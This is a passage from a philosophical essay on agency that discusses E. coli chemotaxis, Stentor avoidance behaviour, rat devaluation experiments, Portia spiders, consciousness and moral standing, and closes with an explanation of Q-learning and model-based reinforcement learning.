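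In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown built a microscope that automatically followed a single cell in three dimensions. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces two of the tracks they recorded in a uniform liquid. A normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, covering about ten times its own length every second. A mutant that can't follow chemicals swam for 7.2 seconds in a single run. The timing of the normal cell's movements is largely random. Berg (1988) reports that the durations of tumbles follow an exponential distribution, so a tumble that has lasted a while is no more likely to end than one that has just begun.

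Berg and Brown also put cells in a gradient of an amino acid that attracts them. Runs towards the higher concentration became longer, while runs the other way lasted about as long as in a uniform liquid. More generally, they found that differences in behaviour lie mainly in the lengths of runs, according to an extract in BioNumbers' *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium*.

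So the cell swims in random directions but keeps going for longer when conditions are improving, rather than turning towards food. Suppose it swims at 0.02 millimetres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds up the gradient and one second down it. Ten runs each way take it 0.3 millimetres up and 0.2 millimetres down, a net gain of 0.1 millimetres, which is fifty times its own length.

### A memory that lasts a few seconds

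Also in 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed how a bacterium can detect that its surroundings are improving. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a liquid with a higher concentration of an attractant. The liquid had no gradient, but the cells stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming up one. The cells were comparing the present with the recent past, rather than one end of the cell with the other. Later experiments suggested that *E. coli* compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it.

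The comparison depends on one fast chemical process and one slow one. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise, through a small messenger protein, so the cell tumbles more. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active within a fraction of a second, and the run continues. Meanwhile a second enzyme, CheR, slowly attaches tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. A third enzyme, CheB, removes the tags, and works faster when CheA is active. The number of tags therefore lags behind the attractant's concentration and serves as a record of what it was a few seconds ago.

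In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that this slow process is a feedback controller of a kind that engineers often build. In a simplified version, let *a* be the activity of CheA and *m* the number of tags on a receptor. CheR adds tags at a steady rate *r*, and CheB removes them at a rate *b* × *a*, so

d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *b* × *a*.

The number of tags stops changing only when *a* = *r*/*b*. This value does not depend on the concentration of food, so once the concentration is steady, the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling whether food is plentiful or scarce. Engineers call this integral feedback, because *m* adds up all the past departures of *a* from its target. Uri Alon and colleagues had found in 1999 that the return was very exact. When they raised the amount of CheR as much as fiftyfold, the usual rate of tumbling changed, but cells still returned to the new rate after a stimulus.

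The bacterium's feedback controller restores a level of enzyme activity inside the cell, and it does so as exactly in broth with far too little food as when food surrounds the cell. In this respect it resembles the widening of the pupil in the dark, which Frankfurt thought was purposive but not something a person guides. The feedback therefore does not show that the bacterium pursues food as a torpedo pursues a ship.

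Another loop passes through the water. Each run changes the concentration the cell meets, which affects how long the run lasts. If someone moves the food, the cell starts to drift toward its new location. This loop brings the cell to food from many starting points, so the argument that the cell guides what it does has to depend on this loop.

### The cell or the circuit?

A handful of proteins control the tumbling, and a mutation in one of them can stop a cell from following chemicals. Damage to a birder's brain could likewise end her search for a robin, so the mutation's effect doesn't show that the protein circuit, rather than the cell, does the swimming. On Buehler's account, the birder guides her search because the system that controls it coordinates much of the rest of her for the sake of her goals.

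*E. coli*'s circuit does some coordinating. According to *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (Desmond, 2023), one of the cell's two most abundant kinds of receptor draws it towards the amino acid aspartate and away from metal ions, and the other draws it towards serine and away from leucine. The receptors form clusters where each receptor's state affects the whole cluster's output, so a single circuit combines many signals to control when the cell tumbles.

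The rest of the cell has less influence. *E. coli* makes few flagella while it has plenty of glucose, so its food supply affects whether it swims in search of more. But this adjustment is slow, because a cell keeps the flagella it already has and passes them on when it divides. From one second to the next, the circuit works largely by itself. Climbing a gradient therefore seems closer to an automatic response like shivering than to an action the whole organism guides, like fetching a jumper.

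### Stentor's four responses

*Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism just visible to the naked eye, is a better candidate. Although it is a single cell, it eats rotifers, which have about a thousand cells and a nervous system. It anchors itself to debris with a sticky holdfast and beats hair-like cilia to draw food into its mouth.

In the early 1900s, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings repeatedly squirted carmine powder at these cells. He reported that a cell first bent away and, if the powder kept coming, changed the beat of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go of its anchorage and swam off. This was hard to reconcile with the view of the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who, according to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, explained the movements of such organisms as reactions to outside forces like light and gravity, much as a plant turns its leaves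 to the sun.

Biologists later stopped believing Jennings, largely because two researchers failed to reproduce his results in 1967. They used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim freely and swam away as soon as they squirted it.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, returned to the right species. Carmine rarely had any effect on their cells, so they used plastic beads in water containing sodium azide. They filmed each cell through a microscope, released a pulse of beads near it through a fine needle, and sent another pulse if the cell seemed to have settled. Before the first pulse, they saw any of the four behaviours in only 10 of 70 observations, and in nine of those it was one of the two milder behaviours.

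The cells varied a great deal, which Jennings had not mentioned. Few went through the whole series, and one contracted 20 times after a single pulse. But the responses typically came in a certain order. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or changed the beat of their cilia. A partly different group of 44 cells both contracted and showed one of these milder responses, and in 40 of them the milder response came first.

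Dexter and colleagues compare this 40 with the 22 they would expect if the order were random. This comparison exaggerates the evidence for an order, because a cell that contracts first may let go at once, before it has a chance to bend, and so be left out of the count. If cells were equally likely to contract or give a milder response each time, and let go after half of their contractions, the milder response would come first in about 33 of the 44. The observed 40 is still higher, but by about 7 rather than 18.

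More surprisingly, in the last step each cell seemed to have about an even chance of letting go after each contraction, however many times it had contracted before. Out of 80 cells, roughly 40 would leave after the first contraction, 20 after the second and 10 after the third.

### Did the cells change their minds?

Dexter and colleagues think the cell "changes its mind" about how to respond to the same irritation, though they acknowledge that the cells may have been reacting to the build-up of sodium azide, a poison, over several pulses. A little poison might make a cell bend, more might make it contract, and still more might make it let go. On this simpler explanation, the cell would go through the series without detecting that its earlier responses had failed.

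The coin toss counts against this explanation of the last step. A cell that has contracted five times has usually met more poison than one that has contracted once, so it should have been more likely to let go, but it wasn't. However, differences between cells could hide such a trend. If some cells let go more readily than others, they would leave early, and the cells that remained could keep the overall rate constant even if each cell became more likely to let go as the poison built up.

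It is also unclear what produces the order of Stentor's responses. Bending, contracting and letting go use different cellular machinery, and something must trigger one response while holding back the others. Dexter and colleagues suspect that the membrane and the layer of protein fibres beneath it do this. Both extend over the whole cell, and the membrane can carry electrical signals like those in neurons. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that the mechanisms of such behaviour in single cells generally remain unclear. If Dexter and colleagues are right, the control of Stentor's behaviour is spread across the cell in a way that *E. coli*'s tumbling circuit is not.

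### Two cases for bacterial agency

Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, thinks that bacteria pursue goals without knowing anything, and argues that the debate about them goes wrong by assuming that agency requires cognition. Anyone who assumes this must regard a bacterium as either a mere automaton or a thinker. Lyon (2015) is sympathetic to the second option and takes up the old idea that microbes "might know their world, not merely bump into it".

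Fulda explains an amoeba's pursuit of a paramecium in the same way as a cheetah's pursuit of a gazelle, although the two hunters use entirely different mechanisms. He also cites how Stentor switches between responses. His test is whether the behaviour adapts when an experimenter changes either the goal or the circumstances.

*E. coli* does only moderately well on this test. It follows food that has moved, but if a mutation removes its receptor for aspartate, it largely stops following aspartate and doesn't find another way to do it. There is better evidence of plasticity in how the cell feeds itself than in how it swims. When glucose is scarce and lactose is present, it switches on the lac operon, a set of genes that let it digest lactose.

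On Desmond's account, an organism acts when it deliberates, in a sense that requires no mind. Two or more of its inherited goals must conflict, natural selection must not have fixed which of them wins, and the organism itself must resolve the conflict. For example, a grazing gazelle that sees a lion has a reason to stay and a reason to run. If it moves a short way off and watches to see whether the lion follows, it is resolving the conflict itself. Desmond doesn't think that pursuing a goal is enough for agency, because selection may have fixed in advance how an organism responds to each kind of stimulus, as an engineer does for a robot lawnmower.

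Desmond leaves open whether *E. coli* ever guides what it does. Natural selection probably determined its attraction to aspartate and serine, which do little for its growth but indicate nutrient-rich surroundings. Sometimes, though, its receptors send conflicting signals, and the cell pauses. What it does next may depend on how its receptors happen to be arranged. Desmond suggests that if the arrangement is peculiar to the individual cell, we have grounds for seeing it as the cell's own rather than as a product of selection.

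This suggestion is not convincing, because an individual peculiarity may be an accident. A slightly bent coin has its own odds of landing heads, but it doesn't decide anything. Desmond himself says that a choice made without decisive input from the senses would be noise. If so, Stentor's coin toss is not deliberation, although Dexter and colleagues treat it as part of a complex decision-making process.

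A better test would be whether a cell resolves the same conflict differently when its needs change. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso offered *E. coli* an attractant and a repellent together. The cells responded to whichever was present at the more effective concentration, as if adding up the two signals. If they always gave the signals the same weights, Desmond would call this calculation rather than deliberation. His case would be stronger if starved cells tolerated more repellent to reach the same food. Even then, he would have to show that natural selection had not fixed this change in response in advance too.

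### A concept without a research programme

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that biologists don't need the concept of agency for cells. They accept that organisms behave as if they had goals, but think this can be explained only by natural selection or by the organism mentally representing a goal. They think only some animals with complex nervous systems represent goals, so natural selection explains the behaviour of a bacterium or a fern without any appeal to agency. They are replying to a growing literature that includes *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, which attributes biology's long neglect of agency to the rise of mechanistic thinking since the seventeenth century.

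They apply the argument to the lac operon, the group of genes that lets a bacterium digest lactose. Like the bacterium, a layer of liquid heated from below has more than one stable state, and it can switch between patterns of flow. We can call the bacterium's switch to lactose a decision, but nobody thinks the liquid decides anything. Biologists can explain how the bacterium switches by describing the proteins that detect glucose and lactose, and why it switches by citing natural selection.

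DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the claim that the whole organism causes what it does. An experimenter can alter a protein or the temperature and see what changes, but can't alter the whole cell while leaving its parts alone, so no experiment could show that the whole and not some part was the cause. This is a good objection to the view that the whole cell is a cause in addition to its parts, but not to the more modest claim that a cell swims by means of its parts.

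Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that they have mistaken a phenomenon for a theory. Photosynthesis is made up of processes such as the absorption of light and the transfer of electrons, so it doesn't compete with them as an explanation. Ball thinks agency is similar. He also thinks that natural selection doesn't remove the need to study how organisms pursue their goals. Selection produced eyes, but we need optics and neuroscience to explain how they work. Likewise, we can know that foxes evolved to chase hares without knowing whether a hungry fox with cubs to look after will chase a particular hare. Ball hopes for a general theory of how organisms set goals and choose between them, though he agrees that some defenders of agency have claimed too much for it.

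Ball is right that selection doesn't explain how an organism controls its behaviour now, but DiFrisco and Gawne can reply that ordinary research into mechanisms does. Biologists can measure how much a leaf photosynthesises, whereas they have no agreed measure of a bacterium's agency. The theory Ball hopes for also doesn't exist yet.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a position between the two sides. They ask whether something could keep itself going and reproduce if placed at random in its normal surroundings. A free-living cell could, but a heart or a gene could not, because it works only in its proper place in something larger. They conclude that the cell is a candidate for having goals, in a weak sense compatible with a full explanation by physics and chemistry.

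Bourrat and Barron think explanations that appeal to goals are useful as shorthand and as a source of hypotheses, but can mislead. For example, biologists once thought that worker bees exist to serve the queen, and so overlooked how far the workers control her. Their test is a sensible way to decide which things might have goals, but a cell could pass it even if its swimming were no more an action than a person's digestion is.

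DiFrisco and Gawne go too far in equating the goals of simple organisms with what selection has favoured. In 2007 Shana Topp and Justin Gallivan engineered *E. coli* to migrate towards theophylline, a drug related to caffeine. Selection had never favoured cells for following theophylline, yet these cells headed towards it. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that selection produced the swimming machinery and the engineers only redirected it. That is true, but it means we have to experiment on a cell to find out what it is heading for, because we can't work that out from the history of selection alone.

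### Two cells and one supply of beads

DiFrisco and Gawne challenge defenders of agency to link goals to something experimenters can detect, other than what an organism ends up doing. A design that psychologists use to study learning would meet this challenge for Stentor. An experimenter would give two cells the same pulses of beads at the same moments. The pulses to both would stop for a while whenever the first cell bent away, but the second cell's behaviour would have no effect on them.

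Both cells would be exposed to the same amount of poison. If Stentor merely has a different threshold for each response, the two cells should behave alike on average over many such pairs. But if a cell changes its response because the previous one failed, the first cell should keep bending, while the second should move on sooner to contracting and letting go.

If the cells did differ in this way, DiFrisco and Gawne could still look for a mechanism and an evolutionary history behind the difference, but they could no longer say that attributing a goal to a single cell has no testable consequences. If the cells behaved alike, Stentor's series of responses would look like reflexes with different thresholds, and Fulda would lose one of his best examples.

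## Whether an agent must represent its goals or be conscious

A bacterium follows aspartate without, as far as anyone knows, having any internal state that represents food. Some philosophers would therefore say that it isn't pursuing food at all. Their main reason is that a goal usually lies in the future. When a rat heads down the left arm of a maze to get cheese, it hasn't reached the cheese yet, and it never will if someone has taken the cheese away. A meal that never happens can't make the rat move, so something already in the rat must, and the obvious candidate is a state that represents getting the cheese.

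Another reason to think that agents must represent their goals is that agents can make mistakes. If a thermostat lets a room reach 22 degrees, we could say that it failed to keep the room at 20 or that it succeeded in keeping it at 22. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that nothing in the thermostat's dispositions determines which description is correct. But if a rat represents the cheese it is trying to get, then it has failed when it doesn't get the cheese.

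Neither argument is decisive. Against the second, Hurley thinks that complex control with an evolved function may be enough to make mistakes possible. The first shows only that something present must explain the behaviour. In the bacterium, that can be a circuit that evolved because it brought earlier bacteria to food. It is harder to explain behaviour without a representation when an animal acts because of what its action would now bring about, even though its past successes all favour doing something else.

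### The rat and the spoiled pellets

A hungry rat that has often pressed a lever for sugar pellets might keep pressing for either of two reasons. The pellets may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, in which case the rat needs no idea of what pressing brings. Or it may have learned that pressing brings pellets, and press because it wants them. As long as the pellets are good, the rat will behave the same way in both cases.

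Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by making rats averse to a food. The rats received sugar pellets and grain pellets. They had to press a lever for one kind, and the other arrived whether or not they pressed. Perez and Dickinson (2019) report in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that the experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For the experimental group this was the food they had pressed for, and for the control group it was the free food. When the lever came back, pressing it no longer delivered anything, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

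The test had to be run without food, because if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats might have stopped only because each press now led to a nasty taste. The control group was needed because illness might make any rat less active. The control rats had also been ill, and a later test confirmed that they were about as averse to the free food as the other group was to the food it had earned. Adams and Dickinson obtained the same result whether the two foods came on separate days or alternated within each session.

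To press less, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is nasty. They had never learned directly that pressing brought something nasty. This is hard to explain unless the rats had an internal state that represented the food.

But in a later experiment, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for a drink (*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, 2005). After a single session in which the drink was sugar solution, eight rats immediately received an injection that caused nausea. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no drink available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but performed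 the first just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and only the half that then tasted the sugar again cut back on the first action.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that the two actions depend on different processes. The action next to the reward depends on simple conditioning, the kind that makes a dog salivate at the sound of a bell. The earlier action depends on how much the rat wants the sugar, which the rat learns by tasting it. Other experimenters have found that rats can cut back without a second taste, so it is uncertain how general this is.

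Hurley reports that the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson count behaviour as intentional only if it responds both to what the animal wants and to what its action brings about. A rat's visits to the place where food arrives fail this test, because the rat keeps going there even when this stops the food from coming. Lever pressing passes, since rats press less when pressing no longer gets them food. Heyes and Dickinson later stressed that their criteria are useful in practice but not logically conclusive, since someone determined to deny that rats have beliefs can always change other assumptions to fit the results.

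### From action to habit

Rats don't always pass the test. Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once he had spoiled the food, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits him with this discovery, which others have since replicated. Psychologists now distinguish goal-directed action, which depends on the current value of its outcome, from habit, which the situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes how a rat with a habit keeps pressing for a pellet that it would refuse if offered.

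The amount of practice is only part of the explanation. Perez and Dickinson describe an experiment that compared two ways of rewarding rats for pressing a lever. In one, every press had the same chance of producing food. In the other, food became available only after a certain time, so extra presses brought little more. Even when presses were equally likely to produce food in both, only the rats rewarded in the first way pressed less after devaluation. Dickinson had already suggested an explanation, which is that a rat learns that pressing causes food by noticing that it gets more when it presses more. After long training it presses at a steady rate and no longer has this experience. He concluded that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit".

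In a more extreme case, Bouton and his colleagues let rats earn food only during a 30-second tone, and many tones passed without food. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, the rats still pressed less when the experimenters spoiled the food, although other methods can create a habit with about 360 rewards. Habits did form when a similar procedure guaranteed a reward in every tone. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once its outcome becomes predictable.

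The change from action to habit does not always go in one direction. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, pressing did not respond to devaluation after two or eight sessions, did so after 16, and had stopped doing so after 31. Habits are also hard to create in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts, one of which repeated the only earlier study to have produced habits in healthy people by overtraining. Volunteers in that study pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos over one day or three. Since people do have habits, these failures are probably due more to the laboratory methods than to the way people form habits.

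### Is a habit something the animal does?

Everyday cases suggest that habitual behaviour can be action, although contrasting "actions" with "habits" implies that a rat pressing a lever out of habit isn't acting. A woman who means to drive to the beach on Saturday may find that she has taken the road to her office. She had no wish to go there, but she was still driving. She stopped at the lights and steered round a cyclist, which she would not have done asleep at the wheel. *Habits in Action* (Pollard 2002) counts habitual behaviour as action. It is automatic, in that the person neither deliberates nor tries, but it remains under her control.

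A rat that presses a lever out of habit guides its movements, even though the value of the pellet no longer affects whether it makes them. It has to walk to the lever, rear up and place its paws, and it would presumably go round an obstacle on the way. A blink at a puff of air, by contrast, follows the puff almost regardless of what else is going on.

Habit and goal can also influence the same movement. Rats that press less after the food is devalued usually still press a little, as *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* points out. The reduction is hard to explain if the pressing is a habit, and the remaining presses are hard to explain if it is goal-directed. The paper proposes that both kinds of process control the pressing, so "habitual" describes a process and not an action. Bouton adds that forming a habit does not erase what the rat has learned about the outcome. An unexpected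 reward or a move to a different box can make its pressing depend on the pellet's value again.

An animal can therefore guide its behaviour without aiming at the outcome that made the behaviour worth learning. It may still have a nearer goal, such as getting the lever down. We could test this by moving the lever or making it stiffer, but if the animal still got the lever down, that would show only persistence and plasticity, which don't obviously require a representation. So passing the devaluation test is good evidence that an animal represents the outcome, but a failure gives us little reason to think the animal isn't acting.

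### A spider that loses sight of its prey

Frankfurt's argument from spiders assumes that they act but have no intentions. It looks doubtful that *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, lack intentions. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross's account of an experiment with them. A spider started on top of a central pole, from which it could see a lure, a dead spider mounted in a lifelike posture. The lure was on one of two ramps, chosen at random, and was too far away to reach by leaping. The spider had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure, then walk to one of two other poles, climb it and follow the path to the lure.

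*Portia* spiders picked the correct pole significantly more often than they would have by guessing, even when they had to walk past the wrong pole first or head directly away from the lure. They had never taken or seen these paths before the test, so they could not have been following a habit.

This is stronger evidence than *Portia*'s behaviour in the wild. One species in the Philippines takes a detour to approach a spitting spider from behind, out of its line of fire. A spitting spider carrying eggs in her mouth has to release them before she can spit, so *Portia* approaches her directly. The slides deny that this behaviour shows planning, and they are right, because natural selection could have produced one response to spiders with eggs and another to spiders without, though it can't have produced a separate response to each layout of poles in a laboratory.

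A simpler explanation of the pole experiment is that *Portia* looks back along the path from the lure and then heads for wherever its gaze ended up. If so, it might not represent the whole route. But it would still need to keep track of the right pole after losing sight of the lure, so some internal state would have to represent the pole or its direction.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* warns that the ability to plan may not be enough to show that spiders have intentions, and poses a dilemma for Frankfurt. If spiders have intentions, his argument has a false premise. If some other kind of representation guides them, then what distinguishes acting from being moved may differ between spiders and humans, and his argument requires it to be the same.

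The answer depends partly on how much we require of an intention. *Portia* seems settled on a destination, since it keeps walking when it can no longer see it. Keeping people settled on a goal is an important part of what intentions do. But intentions as Bratman describes them also fit together into larger plans, and these experiments give no evidence that *Portia* has such plans. *Portia* is an unusual spider, so we can learn little from the experiments about species that sit in their webs and wait.

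### The digger wasp

The digger wasp is supposed to be the best evidence that small animals with simple nervous systems don't plan, though *Portia* may be the best evidence that they do. In the traditional story, the wasp inspects her burrow over and over, which suggests a fixed routine triggered by the cricket's position at the entrance.

Fred Keijzer traced this story in 2013 and found it had always been an exaggeration. It goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published his observations in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and she inspected the burrow every time. But in another colony he found wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three moves. Later studies, the last from 1985, also gave mixed results, so only some wasps repeat the inspection endlessly, and only on some occasions.

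One rigid routine is weak evidence about what wasps can do, and even weaker evidence about spiders. The wasps that kept inspecting the burrow may still have intentions, since an overtrained rat also repeats a pointless routine but may represent its goals in other circumstances. Checking again may not even be pointless, because whatever moved the cricket might also have entered the burrow. The wasps that stopped inspecting don't show that wasps have intentions, because a response can weaken with repetition without any change of plan.

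### Imagining what would happen

The devaluation and detour experiments both test whether an animal can take account of an outcome it isn't currently perceiving. *Agency as a functional kind* (*Mind & Language*, 2026) makes this sort of ability the essence of agency. On this proposal, an agent can make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, meaning it can work out what would happen if it did one thing or another. The proposal draws on computational neuroscience and is meant to cover both natural and artificial agents.

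The article calls this ability "super-explanatory". A super-explanatory property accounts for many of the other features that members of a kind share. Having 79 protons, for example, accounts for gold's colour, density and resistance to rust. If the proposal is right, the ability to model outcomes should likewise explain why agents can change how they pursue a goal, plan ahead and avoid dangers they have never met.

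A rat that stops pressing for spoiled food probably has this ability, and *Portia* may have it too. An overtrained rat would still be an agent, because it has the ability even when it isn't using it. *E. coli* would not be an agent. It compares the present with the last few seconds, but nothing suggests that it models what would happen if it tumbled now. An animal that could only form habits would not be an agent either, even if it learned quickly from rewards and moved very skillfully. That seems too strict for an account of basic agency, for the same reason that it seemed wrong to say the woman on the way to her office wasn't driving.

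The definition also mentions the agent's "actions", which is part of what we wanted to explain. A computer that forecasts floods might model what would happen if engineers opened or closed a barrier, but opening the barrier would be the engineers' action. To explain why, we need some other account of which movements belong to which agent. A defender of the definition can reply that we could pick out clear cases of action first and then discover what explains them, as chemists picked out samples of gold before they knew about protons. This method is reasonable, but it works only if the clear cases have one thing in common, and someone who counts bacteria among the clear cases will not find that they all model outcomes.

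Some philosophers think that even people can act without representing their goals. Hubert Dreyfus and others point to skilled coping, such as driving a familiar road or improvising in a jazz band. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their case, an improviser who had to represent every note and its likely effect would need to process an enormous number of very specific representations very fast. It is simpler to suppose that her trained dispositions respond directly to what the other musicians play. Philosophers also don't agree on what makes an internal state a representation, so it is risky to base a theory of agency on representation.

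Defenders of the standard theory answer that representations need not be conscious, which makes them much less demanding for the agent. They add that the brain can store a movement as a routine and call it up when a larger goal requires it. The improviser also came to the club because she had agreed to play there, and it is hard to explain how she kept that agreement without mentioning some state that represented the time and place.

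The more radical view is that no action requires representation. Adams and Dickinson's results are a problem for this view, because the two groups of rats faced the same lever in the same box, and no feature of their surroundings could explain why one group pressed less. The illness reduced pressing only in rats that had pressed for the food that made them ill. A defender who says that the illness simply changed the rats' dispositions therefore still has to mention what pressing had produced in order to explain the change, and it is then hard to see what the defender gains by denying that the rats represent that outcome.

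Representing a goal therefore seems necessary for some of what agents do, such as planning a route or giving up an action because its outcome is no longer worth having. The case that all action requires it is much weaker, since skilled coping and habit suggest that an agent can guide a movement well without representing the outcome the movement serves. An agent that does represent its goal need not have general concepts like ours. Hurley suggests that a monkey might work out that A outranks C from seeing that A outranks B and B outranks C, yet be unable to reason the same way about which of three trees has the most fruit. The monkey would then have reasons of its own, but they would be tied to social life. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

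### Does an agent have to feel anything?

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be that being. The experiments on rats and *Portia* don't test for this directly, because a state can stand for food and steer an animal towards it whether or not the animal experiences anything.

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that agency presupposes consciousness. He started from the familiar idea that an agent is something whose mental states can cause it to act, and he doubted that something without inner experience could have mental states of the right kind. Most of his argument concerned moral agency, the capacity to be accountable for what one does. A moral agent must be able to deliberate about right and wrong, and Himma held that this requires consciousness. He also thought it makes little sense to praise or punish something that can't experience anything.

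The argument is more convincing for moral agency than for agency in general, since a dog can chase a cyclist without being accountable for it. Much of what guides human action is unconscious. The patient D.F., whose vision was badly damaged by carbon monoxide, could not say how a slot was tilted but could put a card through it at the right angle. Hurley argues that even a reason can be unconscious and still be the agent's own, as when someone deceives herself about why she is avoiding a friend. Himma could reply that these are conscious people with some unconscious states, so they do not show that a wholly unconscious being could act. But he would then need to explain what consciousness contributes to actions that seem to happen without it.

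Balleine and Dickinson have proposed that feelings connect an animal's bodily reactions with its goals. On this view, the rats that had to taste the sugar again learned that they no longer wanted it by feeling disgust when they tasted it. If that is right, goal-directed action in rats depends on feeling. Not every agent would therefore need feelings, since some other signal might do the same job, and habits can form without any such change in what the animal wants.

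Dung gives two reasons for defining agency without reference to consciousness. Consciousness is hard to study, so if agency depended on it, we would be as unsure which things are agents as we are which things are conscious. A separate concept of agency can also explain differences between animals, or between machines, that have nothing to do with experience. Dung leaves open whether an unconscious being could have every capacity of a full agent.

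These are good reasons for researchers to use such a concept, but they don't refute Himma, because consciousness could be hard to detect and still be necessary for agency. A doctor may find it convenient to define an illness by its symptoms, yet be wrong about what the illness is. The better reason to separate agency from consciousness is that we can explain how the rat chooses, and how *Portia* finds the right pole, without first deciding whether they feel anything.

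### Moral standing without feeling

If there could be agents that feel nothing, would they have moral standing? A being has moral standing if we have obligations to it for its own sake, not just because it is useful or dear to someone else. This differs from moral agency, since a baby has moral standing but is not accountable for anything. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Most philosophers agree that sentience is enough for moral standing, but fewer agree that it is necessary. Shelly Kagan, Jonathan Birch and François Kammerer, among others, have expressed sympathy for the idea that some form of agency might be enough without sentience.

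In a 2024 report on the welfare of artificial systems, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and their colleagues treated consciousness and robust agency as two possible routes to moral standing. By robust agency they meant, roughly, the ability to pursue goals by means of one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. Sebo doesn't claim to know that robust agency is enough for moral standing, but he argues that we should give some weight to a being's interests if there is a realistic chance that it matters. Critics can accept this principle and still think the chance is negligible for a being that feels nothing, so the disagreement is still about whether agency alone could matter.

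There is some support for thinking that it could. Most people believe they can wrong someone without affecting her experience, for example by breaking a promise to her that she never finds out was broken. What she wanted seems to matter here, not how she feels. David Chalmers also imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have plans but feel no pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for a trivial convenience.

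But the woman in the promise case can feel, and Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious, so neither case shows that an agent with no experience at all would matter. Dung points out that having goals in the minimal sense can't be enough, because a being may seek some states and avoid others without its interests mattering to it. Planning adds long-term goals, which death would frustrate. This might make killing a planner worse if its goals matter at all, but it doesn't show that they do.

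Birch suggests that a being's interests may matter if it can reflect on them and endorse them. Dung's explanation is that a being that endorses its interests comes to care about them. But this faces a version of Watson's objection to Frankfurt. If an unconscious being's first goal doesn't matter to it, it is unclear why a second state in favour of that goal would make the goal matter to it. Birch's supporters could answer that endorsement expresses the being's whole point of view and is not just one more preference. They would then have to explain how an unconscious being can have a point of view in a sense that matters morally.

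## Whether a designed learning system has goals of its own

Computer scientists use the word "agent" for a program that learns by trial and error to raise a score, without implying that it feels anything or keeps itself alive. Like the rats that pressed levers for pellets, the program gets better at bringing about particular results. But someone decided what would raise the score, so it is natural to suspect that any goals are that person's and not the program's.

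### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system picks one of several actions in each situation, or state. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. "Action" is a technical word here for any output, so its use doesn't show whether the system is an agent. The system has to learn which actions bring the most reward in the long run, not just at the next step.

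Imagine a small robot in a maze. It can open a door, which earns nothing, and behind the door the path forks. Left leads to food, worth 1.0, and right leads to water, worth 0.6. A common method, Q-learning, stores a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes that action there. After each step, the method corrects the number by some fraction of this error:

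*R* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward the robot has just received, and Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the stored value of the best action in the new state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose all the values start at zero and the method corrects half the error each time. After one trip to the left, the value of going left is 0.5. After two it is 0.75, and it keeps rising towards 1.0, while the value of going right rises towards 0.6. Opening the door earns no reward itself, but if γ is 0.9, its value rises towards 0.9 because it leads to the fork, where the best action is worth nearly 1.0.

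Now suppose the food's value falls to 0 before the robot makes another trip. Its stored values are still 1.0 for left and 0.6 for right, so it goes left next. Only a trip that yields less than the stored value can change this. One such trip is enough here because it cuts the value of left to 0.5, below the value of right.

A different system might store a model of the maze, which records that left leads to food and right leads to water. It would keep a separate record of what food and water are worth. To choose, it searches forward, working out where each action leads and how much reward is there. Once the recorded value of food changes to 0, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 0.6, so the system goes right without needing another trial. The same difference separated the rats that stopped pressing for spoiled pellets from the overtrained rats that kept pressing. Engineers call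 systems that search forward "model-based" and those that rely on stored action values "model-free".

### How a state gets its job

Both robots learn, and the philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning was what turned behaviour into action. In his view, a movement is an action if a thought controls it, and a thought controls it if three conditions hold:

- An internal state of the system goes along with some feature of its surroundings.
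- The system learns to make the movement when it is in that state.
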